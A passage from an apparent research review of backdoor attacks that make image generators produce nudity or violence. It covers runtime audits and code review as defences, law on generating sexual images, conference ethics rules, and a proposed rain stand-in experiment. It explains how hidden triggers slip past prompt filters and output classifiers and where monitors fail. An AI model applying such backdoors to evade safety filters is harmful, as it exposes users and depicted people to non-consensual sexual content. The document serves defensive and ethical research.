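A service could also check prompts before generation or pictures afterwards. A filter that looks for sexual words would be unlikely to block these prompts, since they describe ordinary scenes, so the check on the finished picture is more important. Briglia and colleagues write that the models would normally suppress nudity and violence, and they cite Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. But they don't report whether it was switched on or how many of the triggered pictures it would have blocked, which they could have tested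 with the pictures they had.

*EmoAttack* adds little on this question. Wei and colleagues repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with similar results, but used pictures from their own dataset rather than the pornography collection. They reported no tests of a safety filter on the output.

### A code review and an audit

Since this backdoor is in the program, a careful programmer might find it by reading the code. To test this, Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners, mostly doctoral students, a clean and a backdoored version of each of two models, neither of which was an image generator. In the first 15 minutes, the participants chose the versions they preferred without knowing about the backdoor. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred that of the other. Nobody raised a security concern.

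Briglia and colleagues then told the participants that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found it in one of the two models, while several others suspected harmless code. Briglia and colleagues note that 14 people are too few for a general detection rate. The short time limit also made the task harder than a serious security review, although seeing only the relevant files made it easier. A company could also use software to highlight every difference between a downloaded file and the developer's official copy.

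The proposed audit monitors the model while it runs. It learns how the internal representation normally changes from one layer to the next and flags inputs that produce an unusual pattern. In a model that retrieves pictures to match a text query, it flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.9% of clean ones. In a model that answers questions about pictures, it flagged all 500 triggered inputs and 2.6% of clean ones. It could usually identify the trigger word too.

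False alarms would be a problem in a busy service. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, even a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would produce about 260 false alarms for each real attack. The audit also can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered, and Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who planned for it could weaken the signal. Most importantly for nudity, they didn't test the audit on any of the three image generators. Other recent defences still rely on stand-in targets. *BlackMirror* (2026), for example, uses dogs that turn into cats to illustrate the problem it tries to detect.

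### Obtaining, showing and sharing the pictures

The two studies handled harmful pictures very differently.

| | *EmoAttack* | Architectural backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pictures came from | Web searches, a public pornography collection, and generators without safety checks | The backdoored models' own output |
| Who or what scored them | CLIP and survey participants | InstructBLIP and NudeNet |
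| Access to the code | By application | Public |
| Other material held back | The dataset, also by application | One backdoored model |

Wei and colleagues write that most of their own dataset shows animals, and that any pictures of people came from generators. That was a sensible way to avoid using photographs of real victims, but the pornography collection included photographs of real people. Their ethics statement discusses copyright for the three websites they searched, but not whether the people in the explicit pictures were adults or had consented to this use.

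Briglia and colleagues needed no such collection, which is an advantage over *EmoAttack* and *Losing Control*. However, if they made one picture per prompt, their reported rates imply about 20,000 pictures with nudity and slightly more with violence. COCO contains many photographs of children. Briglia and colleagues selected captions that contained the word "of" and mention no step to exclude those about children, so the experiment risked generating nude pictures of minors. They don't discuss this risk or explain what happened to the pictures.

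Automated scoring at least spared human raters from looking at the images, and a smaller test could have used only prompts about adults. Both papers print sample pictures from their attacks, and neither abstract warns readers about them, although *EmoAttack* notes that its explicit examples might traumatise adolescents.

Wei and colleagues are much stricter about release. Researchers who want the code or dataset must explain their purpose to a committee, sign a legal agreement and accept audits. The paper describes the method in detail, so these rules mainly keep people from getting a ready-made tool and the pictures.

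Briglia and colleagues published their code so that others could check the results and develop defences, but withheld a backdoored model that answers questions about pictures and can't generate them. Withholding it therefore does little to prevent misuse of the nudity attack, which requires no training and consists almost entirely of the kind of code they released.

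## What the law lets a researcher generate, keep and share

The law treats separately four things a researcher might do in a backdoor study that uses sexual images: make an image, keep it, show it to someone, and release a model that can make more. Countries differ in which of these they punish. For pictures of adults, legality usually depends on whether the person shown is real and has consented. The rules for pictures of children are much stricter, and in Britain they apply even if the child is not real.

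### Making and keeping images of adults

In England and Wales, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a realistic intimate image of another adult without consent. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the offence, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* set the date. The creator must have acted intentionally, and is not guilty if they reasonably believed that the person consented. The image must look like a photograph or film of that person, so the offence doesn't cover a nude of somebody who doesn't exist or a drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph.

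Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, so someone who made the picture to test a detector is in the same position as someone who made it for fun. Asking another person to make the picture is a separate offence, with a defence of reasonable excuse that the government must review. A team that commissioned test images from a contractor might rely on that defence, but it is unsettled whether research counts as a reasonable excuse.

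Wu and colleagues generated sexually explicit pictures of a specific person to measure how well their protection worked. A team in England that repeated the test today with a real person would need that person's consent.

*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the law in other countries. The table shows the main differences for sexual deepfakes of adults.

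| | Making | Keeping | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | A crime without consent | Not part of the creation offence | A crime without consent |
| South Korea | Up to 7 years in prison | Up to 3 years, also for buying or watching | A crime |
| United States | Not covered by the federal Take It Down Act, but a crime in some states | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | Up to 2 years under the Take It Down Act |
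| European Union | Depends on the country; up to 1 year in the Netherlands | Depends on the country; up to 1 year in the Netherlands | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 |

In South Korea, a laboratory could face legal risk for storing the pictures, and so might a volunteer who looked at them to score them. In the United States, the law can vary by state. Wilfully generating a sexual picture of an identifiable person without consent carries up to five years in prison in Florida, while the maximum for producing one in Texas is a year.

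### Showing the images

An image that a research team can lawfully make may still be illegal to publish. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image of an identifiable person, including an AI-generated one. Its exceptions include reasonable, good-faith disclosure for a legitimate scientific purpose. That might protect a team that shows a few images to a reviewer, but it is less certain to protect one that puts them in a paper anyone can download, since the team could nearly always have masked them or reported only the numbers.

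Intention matters more in some countries than in others. In the Republic of Ireland, according to Bailie, publishing such an image is an offence if the publisher intended harm or was reckless about causing it. A researcher there would have a stronger defence than one in a country where only consent counts, but could still be found reckless if the person depicted was recognisable.

Since May 2026, websites in the United States have had to remove reported images within 48 hours. Britain introduced the same limit on 29 June 2026, in section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Sites there must also remove any copies they have identified. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU has no fixed deadline.

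These duties apply to images, so they would help a woman remove her picture from a paper's online supplement but wouldn't help her remove a backdoored model that could generate such a picture without containing one.

### Releasing a backdoored model

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is three years. British nationals and organisations can commit the offence abroad, and a manager who consents to an organisation's offence is also guilty.

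A court would consider what a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think the generator was for. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, present the measure as a ban on nudification tools, so a university laboratory is not the obvious target. A backdoored face generator also has an innocent everyday use. But the researchers would have adapted it to produce nudes, and their paper would describe the trigger and how often it worked. A reasonable person who knew this could well conclude that at least the hidden function was a generator of intimate images.

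Making such a model is enough to commit the offence, even if the researcher keeps it private. The offence doesn't cover possession alone, so a second laboratory that only received a copy for testing would not commit it, though the first would have supplied the model.

The researchers would have two defences, and would have to prove whichever one they used. One is that they took all reasonable steps to stop anyone using the model to create intimate images of people without their consent. A team that kept the model on an isolated computer and deleted it afterwards would have a much better case than one that uploaded it together with the trigger. Access by application, which Wei and colleagues chose for EmoAttack, falls somewhere in between. The other defence is that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Research on finding hidden nudity functions seems to qualify, but the offence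 is only five months old, and it is unclear how far courts will extend the defence to academic work.

Withholding the trained model may not be enough. Briglia and colleagues published the code for their nudity attack, which needs no training. A program counts as a "thing" under the Act, so a British team that did the same today would need a defence for the code as well.

A site that hosts the file isn't liable if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A researcher who reports a malicious adapter therefore gives the site a strong legal reason to remove it.

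The EU regulates the system. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that generate CSAM. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an experiment that stays in the laboratory. A public release is riskier because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. How the ban applies to an openly shared model with a hidden function is unsettled. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of such models, which suggests they don't think the present wording clearly does.

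European data protection law also applies. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician uses personal data without a lawful basis. The law makes some allowances for research, but a team would struggle to justify using a real person's likeness when an invented one would do.

### Generated images of children

*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the new offences, explains that it is a crime in Britain to make, possess or distribute CSAM, whether or not AI generated it. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. A 2009 law covers possession of other sexual images of children, such as drawings. Neither law requires that a real child was involved. The government's reasons include that offenders use generated images to groom and blackmail children, and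 that large numbers of realistic fakes could make real victims harder to identify.

A good purpose gives a researcher little protection. According to the CPS's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, courts use an objective test to decide whether an image is indecent, so the researcher's motive doesn't affect that decision. Someone accused only of possessing an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but that defence doesn't cover making one, which includes generating it. The Protection of Children Act 1978 does excuse someone who can prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but it is unsettled whether a safety experiment would meet that test.

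The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that people who test AI tools risk committing an offence if they inadvertently produce criminal images. The danger is greatest in large automated experiments. A British team that repeated Briglia and colleagues' nudity test without excluding captions about children would be taking a serious legal risk as well as an ethical one.

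Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child abuse images, with a maximum of five years in prison. It had not come into force by August 2026. According to the government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. A general image model that someone could misuse is therefore unlikely to count. The offence would cover making or keeping a model with a backdoor built to produce CSAM, even if its makers never triggered the backdoor. People working to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence. Unlike the similar defence for making an image, it doesn't require them to prove that what they did was necessary.

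### A narrow exception in the United States

American law is less settled because the Constitution protects some possession of obscene material at home. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of children. The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* stated that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM."

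ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge, possession. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges considered themselves bound by two Supreme Court decisions. The first, from 1969, protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and the second, from 2002, rejected the government's main arguments for banning sexual images of children who don't exist.

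The Anderegg ruling helps researchers very little. According to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), it protects only possession in the home of images that don't depict a particular child. A university laboratory isn't a home, and the court didn't dismiss the charges of producing and distributing the images. Another federal court rejected a similar constitutional argument, and a jury then convicted the defendant of receiving and possessing generated images, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. The Supreme Court may have to settle the matter, and Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, notes that the judge who wrote the Anderegg opinion invited it to reconsider its precedents. Gullon-Scott also notes that Britain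 has no comparable constitutional rule.

### Permission to test

The strict rules hinder safety work, because the most direct way to learn whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies wanting to test for this are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". The same applies to testing for extreme pornography and non-consensual images of adults. Companies therefore can't check whether their safeguards work.

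The British approach is to authorise particular testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of who might qualify. The original plan covered only child abuse material, but *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extended it to the two kinds of adult material. An authorised tester would have a defence to specified crimes committed during the work, including making and possessing CSAM and creating an intimate image of an adult without consent.

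Authorisation would come with conditions and possibly fees, and a tester who broke the conditions could be fined. An expert group will help set the conditions. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the group's tasks include preventing leaks and supporting researchers who may find the work distressing.

This defence is not yet safe to rely on. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only allow ministers to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. There was no sign of them in early December.

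The scheme may also be a poor fit for backdoor research. It covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material or was made for that purpose. Checking a suspicious adapter for a hidden function would clearly qualify, but building a new backdoored model to demonstrate an attack might not. The list of crimes the defence covers also omits section 99, the offence of making or supplying an intimate image generator, though ministers can add to the list. So an authorised team could currently have a defence for the pictures it generated but not for the model it built to generate them.

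The United States has no federal equivalent. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn writes that company testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas is among the states that have made an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their models. A more limited bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that screen their training data in good faith for abuse images, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. Such screening is different from generating images to test a model.

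### Testing without making the images

Researchers can learn a lot without creating anything illegal. They can use a harmless target to study how a backdoor works and to compare detectors. A developer can have a model's training data checked against child-protection organisations' records of known abuse images, without anyone viewing the pictures, to judge whether the model is likely to have learned from such material. With some text-to-image attacks, a defender can compare embeddings to see that a trigger has changed a prompt's meaning, and stop before the model generates an image.

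Researchers can study what is already online without generating or downloading any images, as Hawkins et al. and Shultz et al. did. Researchers testing an editing tool can use a picture of an invented adult.

For CSAM, all these methods give only indirect evidence. Tech Policy Press reports that cleaning the training data may not be enough to stop a model from producing such images, which is the best argument for authorised testing. It doesn't justify unauthorised testing in the meantime, and researchers rarely need direct evidence about CSAM to demonstrate a new backdoor.

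### A nude target in a celebrity face model

Suppose a university team in England has a generator trained on photographs of celebrities and wants to add a trigger that makes it produce nudes.

If the trigger makes the model undress recognisable celebrities, the team commits the creation offence with each picture it generates, unless the person shown has consented or the team reasonably believes so. Neither fame nor appearing in a public dataset counts as consent. The team could avoid this by using, as the target, one fixed picture of an adult performer who has agreed to the experiment. The agreement should cover the original picture, generated versions of it and their publication. There is still a risk if the backdoor works imperfectly, as in Lapid and Dubin's ControlNet experiment, where the outputs were rough copies of the target. If a celebrity's face remained recognisable on the performer's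 body, the performer's consent would not be enough.

The team might instead train the backdoor on pictures of invented adults. It would then need no real person's consent, but a generator trained on pictures of celebrities may still produce a face that looks like one of them. The offence requires intention, and it is unsettled whether a team that expected some likenesses and continued anyway would have intended them. A generator trained on invented faces would largely avoid the problem.

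Age is a greater danger. The team would have to remove every photograph of a person under 18 from the training data, and some outputs might still look like children. Such an output could be a pseudo-photograph of a child even though the team wanted only adults. A backdoor that produces a fixed picture of a performer whose age the team has checked is much safer in this respect than one that generates new bodies.

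Even if every picture is lawful, the team has adapted a model to produce nudes and may need a defence under section 99. The case against the team is stronger if the model can undress anyone than if it can only return the consenting performer's picture. Publishing the success rate without the model or the trigger would help the team show that it had taken all reasonable steps. British researchers who moved the experiment abroad would still be at risk under British law, and could face additional risk under local law. In South Korea, the team could also be punished for keeping or watching pictures of celebrities who hadn't consented, and in the Netherlands for possessing them.

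If the team uses a stop sign as the target, as Rawat and colleagues did in their face generator, none of these offences applies. The team can share the model and the trigger with anyone who wants to test a detector, but it still needs a lawful basis for using the celebrities' photographs.

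## How researchers justify these experiments, and the limits they set

A lawful experiment can still wrong the people in its pictures, so research conferences have their own ethical rules and can reject a paper that breaks them. Security researchers usually start from the Menlo Report, guidance on computer research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 and has since archived. It has four principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, usually by asking for their consent. Beneficence means weighing a study's likely harms against its benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, and respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open about the research.

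USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, says in its 2025 guidelines that the first two principles reflect different kinds of ethics. Beneficence means judging an act by its results, while respect for persons means upholding people's rights even when violating them would do no tangible damage.

Weighing harms against benefits can lead to a different judgment of a backdoor study than respect for persons does. Suppose a team generates a nude picture of a celebrity on an isolated computer, measures it and deletes it. She will probably never know, and the result may improve a detector, so the benefits could outweigh the harms. But the team has made a sexual image of her without her agreement, which counts heavily against the experiment under respect for persons. USENIX asks authors who face such a conflict to explain what they decided and why, and reminds them that sometimes the most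 ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

### What four conferences ask

The table compares USENIX's rules with those of three other large conferences: IEEE S&P (also security), NeurIPS (machine learning) and CVPR (computer vision). All the rules are from 2026 except IEEE S&P's request to discuss misuse, which comes from its 2027 call for papers.

| Conference | Harmful content and methods | People who never consented | Disclosure | Researchers' wellbeing |
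|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | Treat exposure to disturbing content as a harm, and justify both doing and publishing the research | Consider everyone affected, including people whose privacy or right to consent the study may violate | Tell whoever can fix a flaw as soon as possible, or argue for another timetable | Explain the risks to the team and how the team reduced them |
| IEEE S&P | Discuss how others could use a new attack for harm | Describe the steps that protect people identified in the data | Tell those affected by the deadline for replying to reviewers | No specific rule |
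| NeurIPS | Consider foreseeable misuse; no work that facilitates illegal activity | Ask for explicit consent when creating a dataset of real people, or explain why this was impossible | Follow the system owner's procedure | No specific rule |
| CVPR | Offer defences with a new attack, and replace a harmful application that is incidental | Explain whether people consented and whether the use could degrade or embarrass them | No set procedure | No specific rule |

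The conferences differ in how firmly they enforce these rules. For 2026, USENIX required a separate ethics appendix and could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. For 2027, it strongly encourages the appendix but doesn't require it, and reviewers will still judge the ethics. CVPR tells reviewers not to reject a paper only because it lacks a discussion of negative effects. NeurIPS (2026) says that rejection on ethical grounds is rare and that in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) compared the calls for papers and review forms of four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 people in the field. They argue that closer alignment between conferences would make decisions more consistent and reduce uncertainty for researchers.

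A university ethics board may not fill the gaps, because these boards mainly protect research participants. NeurIPS requires authors to go through their institution's process when researchers, or a technical system, interact directly with participants. A team that downloads celebrity portraits and trains a generator interacts with nobody, so its board may conclude that there is nothing to review. The *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* has a broader rule in its call for papers. It asks authors whether a board approved the work or waived review if the work analyses data derived from people, even anonymised data, or may otherwise put people at risk.

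Board approval doesn't settle whether an experiment is ethical either. USENIX doesn't expect boards to understand security research well, and CCS, another security conference, calls approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". But if a board has approved a paper's use of personal data, CVPR requires only that the paper report the approval. A board could carefully review a survey in which volunteers rate explicit pictures, because the volunteers are participants, yet never consider the woman shown in the pictures.

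### Warning the defenders

Researchers usually justify a backdoor paper as a warning to people who can defend against the attack. Struppek and colleagues made this argument when they published the Rickrolling attack. Researchers who make it assume that defenders don't already know about the weakness, can do something about it, and will act before attackers make much use of the method.

But publishing an attack can help attackers more than defenders, because it gives away a working method and may not offer a working defence. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that research can enable malicious actors by disclosing tools and methods. Struppek and colleagues suggested scanning prompts for non-Latin letters, but thought this would probably fail against emojis and acronyms, and left better defences to future work.

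Within about two years of BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, other researchers had built the defences DisDet, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion and tested them on those attacks or similar ones. Zhao and colleagues used the published Rickrolling code to build Buster, which blocks sexual prompts. All of these researchers would have had much less to work with if the attacks had stayed secret, so there is good evidence that publishing attacks leads to defences in the laboratory.

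There is little evidence that those defences reach users. The two large sharing sites in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study didn't check the weights of uploaded files. Publishing only defences wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers can adapt those too, as Wei and colleagues did with Wu's method.

The warning is therefore a good reason to publish a new kind of attack that other researchers can study, but a weaker reason to publish another demonstration of a weakness that sites haven't addressed. Reporting that weakness directly to the sites would probably do more good.

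### Whether attackers would find the method anyway

Researchers can also argue that determined attackers would eventually discover the method themselves. The field's history gives this some support, since BadDiffusion and the very similar TrojDiff appeared within months of each other, and two teams published attacks on ControlNet a year apart.

However, these were all trained researchers who read much the same literature. Someone who wants sexual images of a real person has easier ways to get them and may never look for a backdoor. Even if discovery were inevitable, immediate publication could still cause harm. USENIX also starts from the premise that attackers may find a flaw on their own, but concludes that researchers who know about it should promptly tell whoever can fix it.

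A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that defenders need a time $d$ to protect users after they learn of an attack. If researchers publish without warning, users are exposed for that time. If researchers stay silent, attackers find the method with probability $q$ and use it for a time $u$ before defenders notice. Defenders then still need $d$ to respond. Publication gives the shorter expected exposure when

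$$d < q\,(u+d)$$

If a fix takes six months and an attack would go unnoticed for 18 months, publication is better when the probability of rediscovery is above 25%. If the fix takes five years, that probability must be above 77%. The calculation does not account for the possibility that publication gives the method to many attackers at once, which would weaken the case for publishing.

Telling the sites first and waiting for them to act would avoid most of the exposure, unless somebody else found the method in the meantime. The argument that others would find the method anyway is therefore strongest when researchers notify the sites privately and a fix is realistic. A fix is often unlikely for openly shared models, because a site can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

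### When a test needs a realistic target

Both of those arguments concern publishing a method. Researchers need a further reason to use explicit pictures, and the obvious one is that a realistic test needs a realistic target. This reason holds if harmful content gives different results from a harmless stand-in, the difference matters to the research question, and no less harmful test would reveal it.

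Under CVPR's guidelines, researchers should replace a harmful application with a harmless one if it is incidental to the main contribution, and still mention the possible misuse. The guidelines' extreme example is classifying birds instead of people's ethnicities. If the harm is inseparable from the contribution, researchers should consider whether the scientific merits outweigh it.

By that standard, the explicit picture in Lapid and Dubin's ControlNet experiment was incidental, since any fixed picture would have worked. Nudity was closer to essential for Briglia and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a backdoor could make a model produce content that its developers had tried to suppress. A successful attack that produces cats is no evidence that an attacker could get nudity from a model whose developers had filtered it out.

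A realistic target is ethically justified only if researchers measure what makes it realistic. Neither paper tested a separate safety filter or a harmless target for comparison. Researchers could also answer some of the remaining questions without a backdoor. For example, they could check whether a filtered model can still draw nudity by trying a few direct prompts for an invented adult.

Researchers can't rely much on precedent to justify an experiment. USENIX tells authors not to assume that the ethics analysis of a similar past study applies to their own, partly because knowledge and technology change. For example, researchers may now learn little from using an explicit target that was informative in 2023.

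### Pictures of people who never agreed

Experiments with realistic sexual targets need source images, and computer scientists have often taken such images from the web. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025) reviewed 153 computing papers that used real nude images and found none that discussed whether the people shown had consented. More than half the papers printed example images, some with uncensored faces, and five released their datasets publicly.

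Almost two-thirds of the papers created a new dataset, and a fifth of those gave no source. Others took pictures from Reddit, 4chan and similar sites where people often share intimate images without consent. One used images described as coming from hidden cameras. A few used search criteria vague enough to include minors. Cintaqia and colleagues argue that even a picture someone posted willingly becomes non-consensual material when researchers collect it for a purpose the person doesn't know about.

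Datasets of faces raise a milder version of the same problem. The NeurIPS rule on explicit consent applies to authors who create a dataset, not to those who download an existing one such as CelebA. CVPR encourages authors to check consent in existing datasets but doesn't require it. A portrait that is unobjectionable in a study of face generation may be degrading in a study that makes the same generator produce nudes. CVPR's question about degrading uses is therefore more relevant here than whether the dataset is public.

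The consent problem also applies to the software that researchers use to avoid looking at explicit pictures. Developers typically train nudity detectors on nude images from the web. Briglia and colleagues used NudeNet for scoring, which Cintaqia and colleagues name as one of the large and well-known datasets in this field. A team that scores its results with an existing detector still benefits from the images used to train it, even if the team collects none itself.

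### Limits on the target

The strictest limit is to replace the harmful target with a harmless one. This protects anyone who might appear in the pictures or have to look at them, and it lets the team release the whole experiment. The team learns almost as much this way when the target is one fixed picture, but less when the question involves a varied category, a subject that developers tried to remove, or a filter designed for nudity.

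Researchers can avoid sexualising a particular person by using generated pictures of fictional adults. A team can still learn most of what it would from real photographs about varied sexual content, but not whether a backdoor can reproduce somebody's likeness. An invented person may still resemble a real one or look younger than intended, and the generator probably learned to draw bodies from photographs of people who never agreed to that use.

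A team can use real photographs if the people in them consent. Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust with participatory governance, which would hold nude and sexual images that people knowingly provide for research. They want consent to be ongoing, so contributors could presumably withdraw. The team would then have to delete the contributor's pictures and retrain or destroy any model trained on them. A collection of volunteered pictures would also be small and might not resemble the ones attackers would use. Chu and colleagues needed 36,000 doctored pictures for one of their face experiments, so consenting performers are a more practical source for a single target picture than for a whole class.

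A weaker rule excludes only identifiable people, for instance by cropping out faces. This makes recognition less likely, although a tattoo or a room may still identify someone. The rule doesn't address the lack of consent, and it prevents the team from studying likeness, which matters most for deepfakes.

A team has to exclude minors whatever other limits it chooses. In its 2024 guidelines, CVPR asks researchers whether they have the right safeguards for work with minors and how they filter pornographic images when collecting a dataset. In a backdoor study, the safeguards should cover the prompts and the ordinary training pictures as well as the target. This means the team can't directly measure whether the model would produce child abuse images, and it should leave that question to authorised testers.

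### Limits on who sees and receives the results

Scoring images with a classifier spares people from having to look at every picture. *SoK: Safer Digital-Safety Research Involving At-Risk Users* (2023) counts harm to researchers as research harm, and USENIX wants the most junior team members to be free to decide what is right for them. Cintaqia and colleagues told everyone on their team about the material beforehand and offered free therapy sessions to authors who might encounter abuse.

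Whittaker et al. interviewed researchers who study extremism and found that they wanted more support for their welfare but feared that closer oversight would make ethics approval harder or even impossible to get. The interviews are evidence that these researchers need more support, but they don't measure how often the work causes lasting distress. The research on bloody news images gives some reason for caution, although it concerns the public's exposure to real violence. A sensible team would reduce exposure without waiting for better figures.

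The cost of automatic scoring is accuracy. Suppose a classifier flags a share $s$ of truly explicit pictures and a share $f$ of harmless ones. If it flags a share $r$ of the triggered pictures, the true success rate is

$$\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

If a classifier catches 90% of explicit pictures, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 80% of a model's pictures overall, then about 88% of the pictures are actually explicit. This correction depends on accurate error rates, which may be different for the odd pictures that a backdoored model makes. Someone may therefore have to check a small sample by eye. Even if no one looks at the pictures, the experiment still produces explicit material.

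Blurring protects readers and, if it covers the face, helps to protect the person shown. But readers can't judge the quality of a blurred picture, and they rarely learn much from it beyond what is in the numbers. McDonald, Qin and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to leave examples out. They also recommend that researchers consider whether the work is necessary, disclose how they store and delete the dataset, and not redistribute it.

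Restricting the data also means that outsiders have to trust more of the analysis, as in two recent studies of real abuse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which examines requests for fake nudes on 4chan, kept its data within the research team to spare victims further harm and other researchers needless exposure. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) analysed images from X with open-source models on the team's own computers so that no outside company received them, and it prints no generated images or detailed prompts.

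The Grok study also shows that careful handling doesn't remove every conflict. The researchers had an ethics board's approval and first asked X for access under the EU's Digital Services Act. When X declined, they collected public posts in a way they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. They argued that the public interest outweighed the limited harm.

Withholding a backdoored model's weights stops other people from downloading a finished tool, but it also stops them from checking the results or testing a detector. It protects very little when people can use the published code to recreate the model in minutes. Authors can instead restrict access. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers confidential access, where possible, to material that is too risky to publish. NeurIPS suggests controlled release, for example to users who accept a code of conduct.

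Notifying the sites that host such models restricts the experiment less than any other limit. It protects future users and takes the researchers some time, but it doesn't reduce what they can learn. USENIX expects authors to name whom they told and report the outcome. If a weakness affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Cintaqia and colleagues were also notifying publishers and dataset hosts about the nude images they had found in research papers. Notifying people works only if they can act on what they're told, so a useful report to a sharing site would include a way to check for the backdoor as well as a description of it.

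### A safety filter that blocks rain

Suppose a team wants to know whether a backdoor can get sexual pictures past a text-to-image service's safety filters. The service checks the prompt for forbidden words, then runs a classifier on the finished picture. The team could use rain as a stand-in for sexual content and set both checks to block rain.

Rain is a better stand-in for nudity than a simple object because it has borderline cases. A wet street or a grey sky may or may not count as rain, much as a swimsuit may or may not count as explicit. A request for people under umbrellas can also imply rain without using the word, just as a request for someone taking a shower can imply nudity. To imitate a developer who filtered nudity from the training data, the team could train a small model on a set of pictures with most of the rainy ones removed.

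The team would then build a backdoor that adds rain when an innocent prompt contains the trigger. If $g$ is the share of triggered pictures that show rain and $b$ is the share of those that the classifier blocks, the share of triggered pictures that reach the user with rain in them is

$$L = g\,(1-b)$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 triggered pictures show rain and the classifier blocks 810 of them. Then $g$ and $b$ are both 90%, and 90 rainy pictures, or 9% of the total, reach the user. These invented numbers show why the experiment needs a comparison. The team should also ask a clean model for rain directly, with the prompt check switched off, and run the same classifier on the results.

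If the classifier blocks 97% of the rain pictures requested from the clean model but only 90% of those triggered in the backdoored one, the backdoor has made rain harder to detect. If it blocks 90% of both, the backdoor has evaded only the prompt check, and the classifier misses the other 10% because of its ordinary weakness. *Losing Control* and the architectural backdoor study don't compare triggered and requested pictures in this way, so they can't show which is happening.

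The harmless category also has scientific advantages. People can inspect all the pictures, so the team doesn't have to rely on one classifier to judge another. The team can repeat the experiment with several training runs, release the models and let other researchers test defences on them. It can also study an attacker who trains the backdoor to fool the classifier. With real sexual content, that experiment would produce a model for evading filters that services use. Even with the harmless category, the team would have to consider this risk before publishing the method, since someone could apply it to nudity.

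Findings that depend on the order of the checks should carry over to sexual content. If a prompt contains only innocent words, a prompt check will miss the hidden trigger whether the target is rain or nudity, but a check on the finished picture might catch either. The ranking of defences may also carry over, especially if it stays the same for other harmless categories.

The 9% figure would not apply to sexual content. A real NSFW classifier was trained on different pictures and makes different mistakes, perhaps on drawings or unusual poses. Developers may have removed nudity more or less thoroughly than the team removed rain. A service may also choose a stricter threshold for sexual content, accepting more false alarms because one missed picture matters more.

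The service's owner could narrow the gap by running its real classifier on explicit pictures from consenting adults, without building a sexual backdoor. If the classifier missed 5% of those pictures and the rain backdoor worked 90% of the time, a first estimate of the leak would be 4.5%. That estimate assumes that triggered sexual pictures are no harder to detect than ordinary ones and that the backdoor works as often with nudity as with rain. Checking these assumptions would require generating explicit pictures, but a small test with fictional adults, run by a team with legal permission, could be enough.
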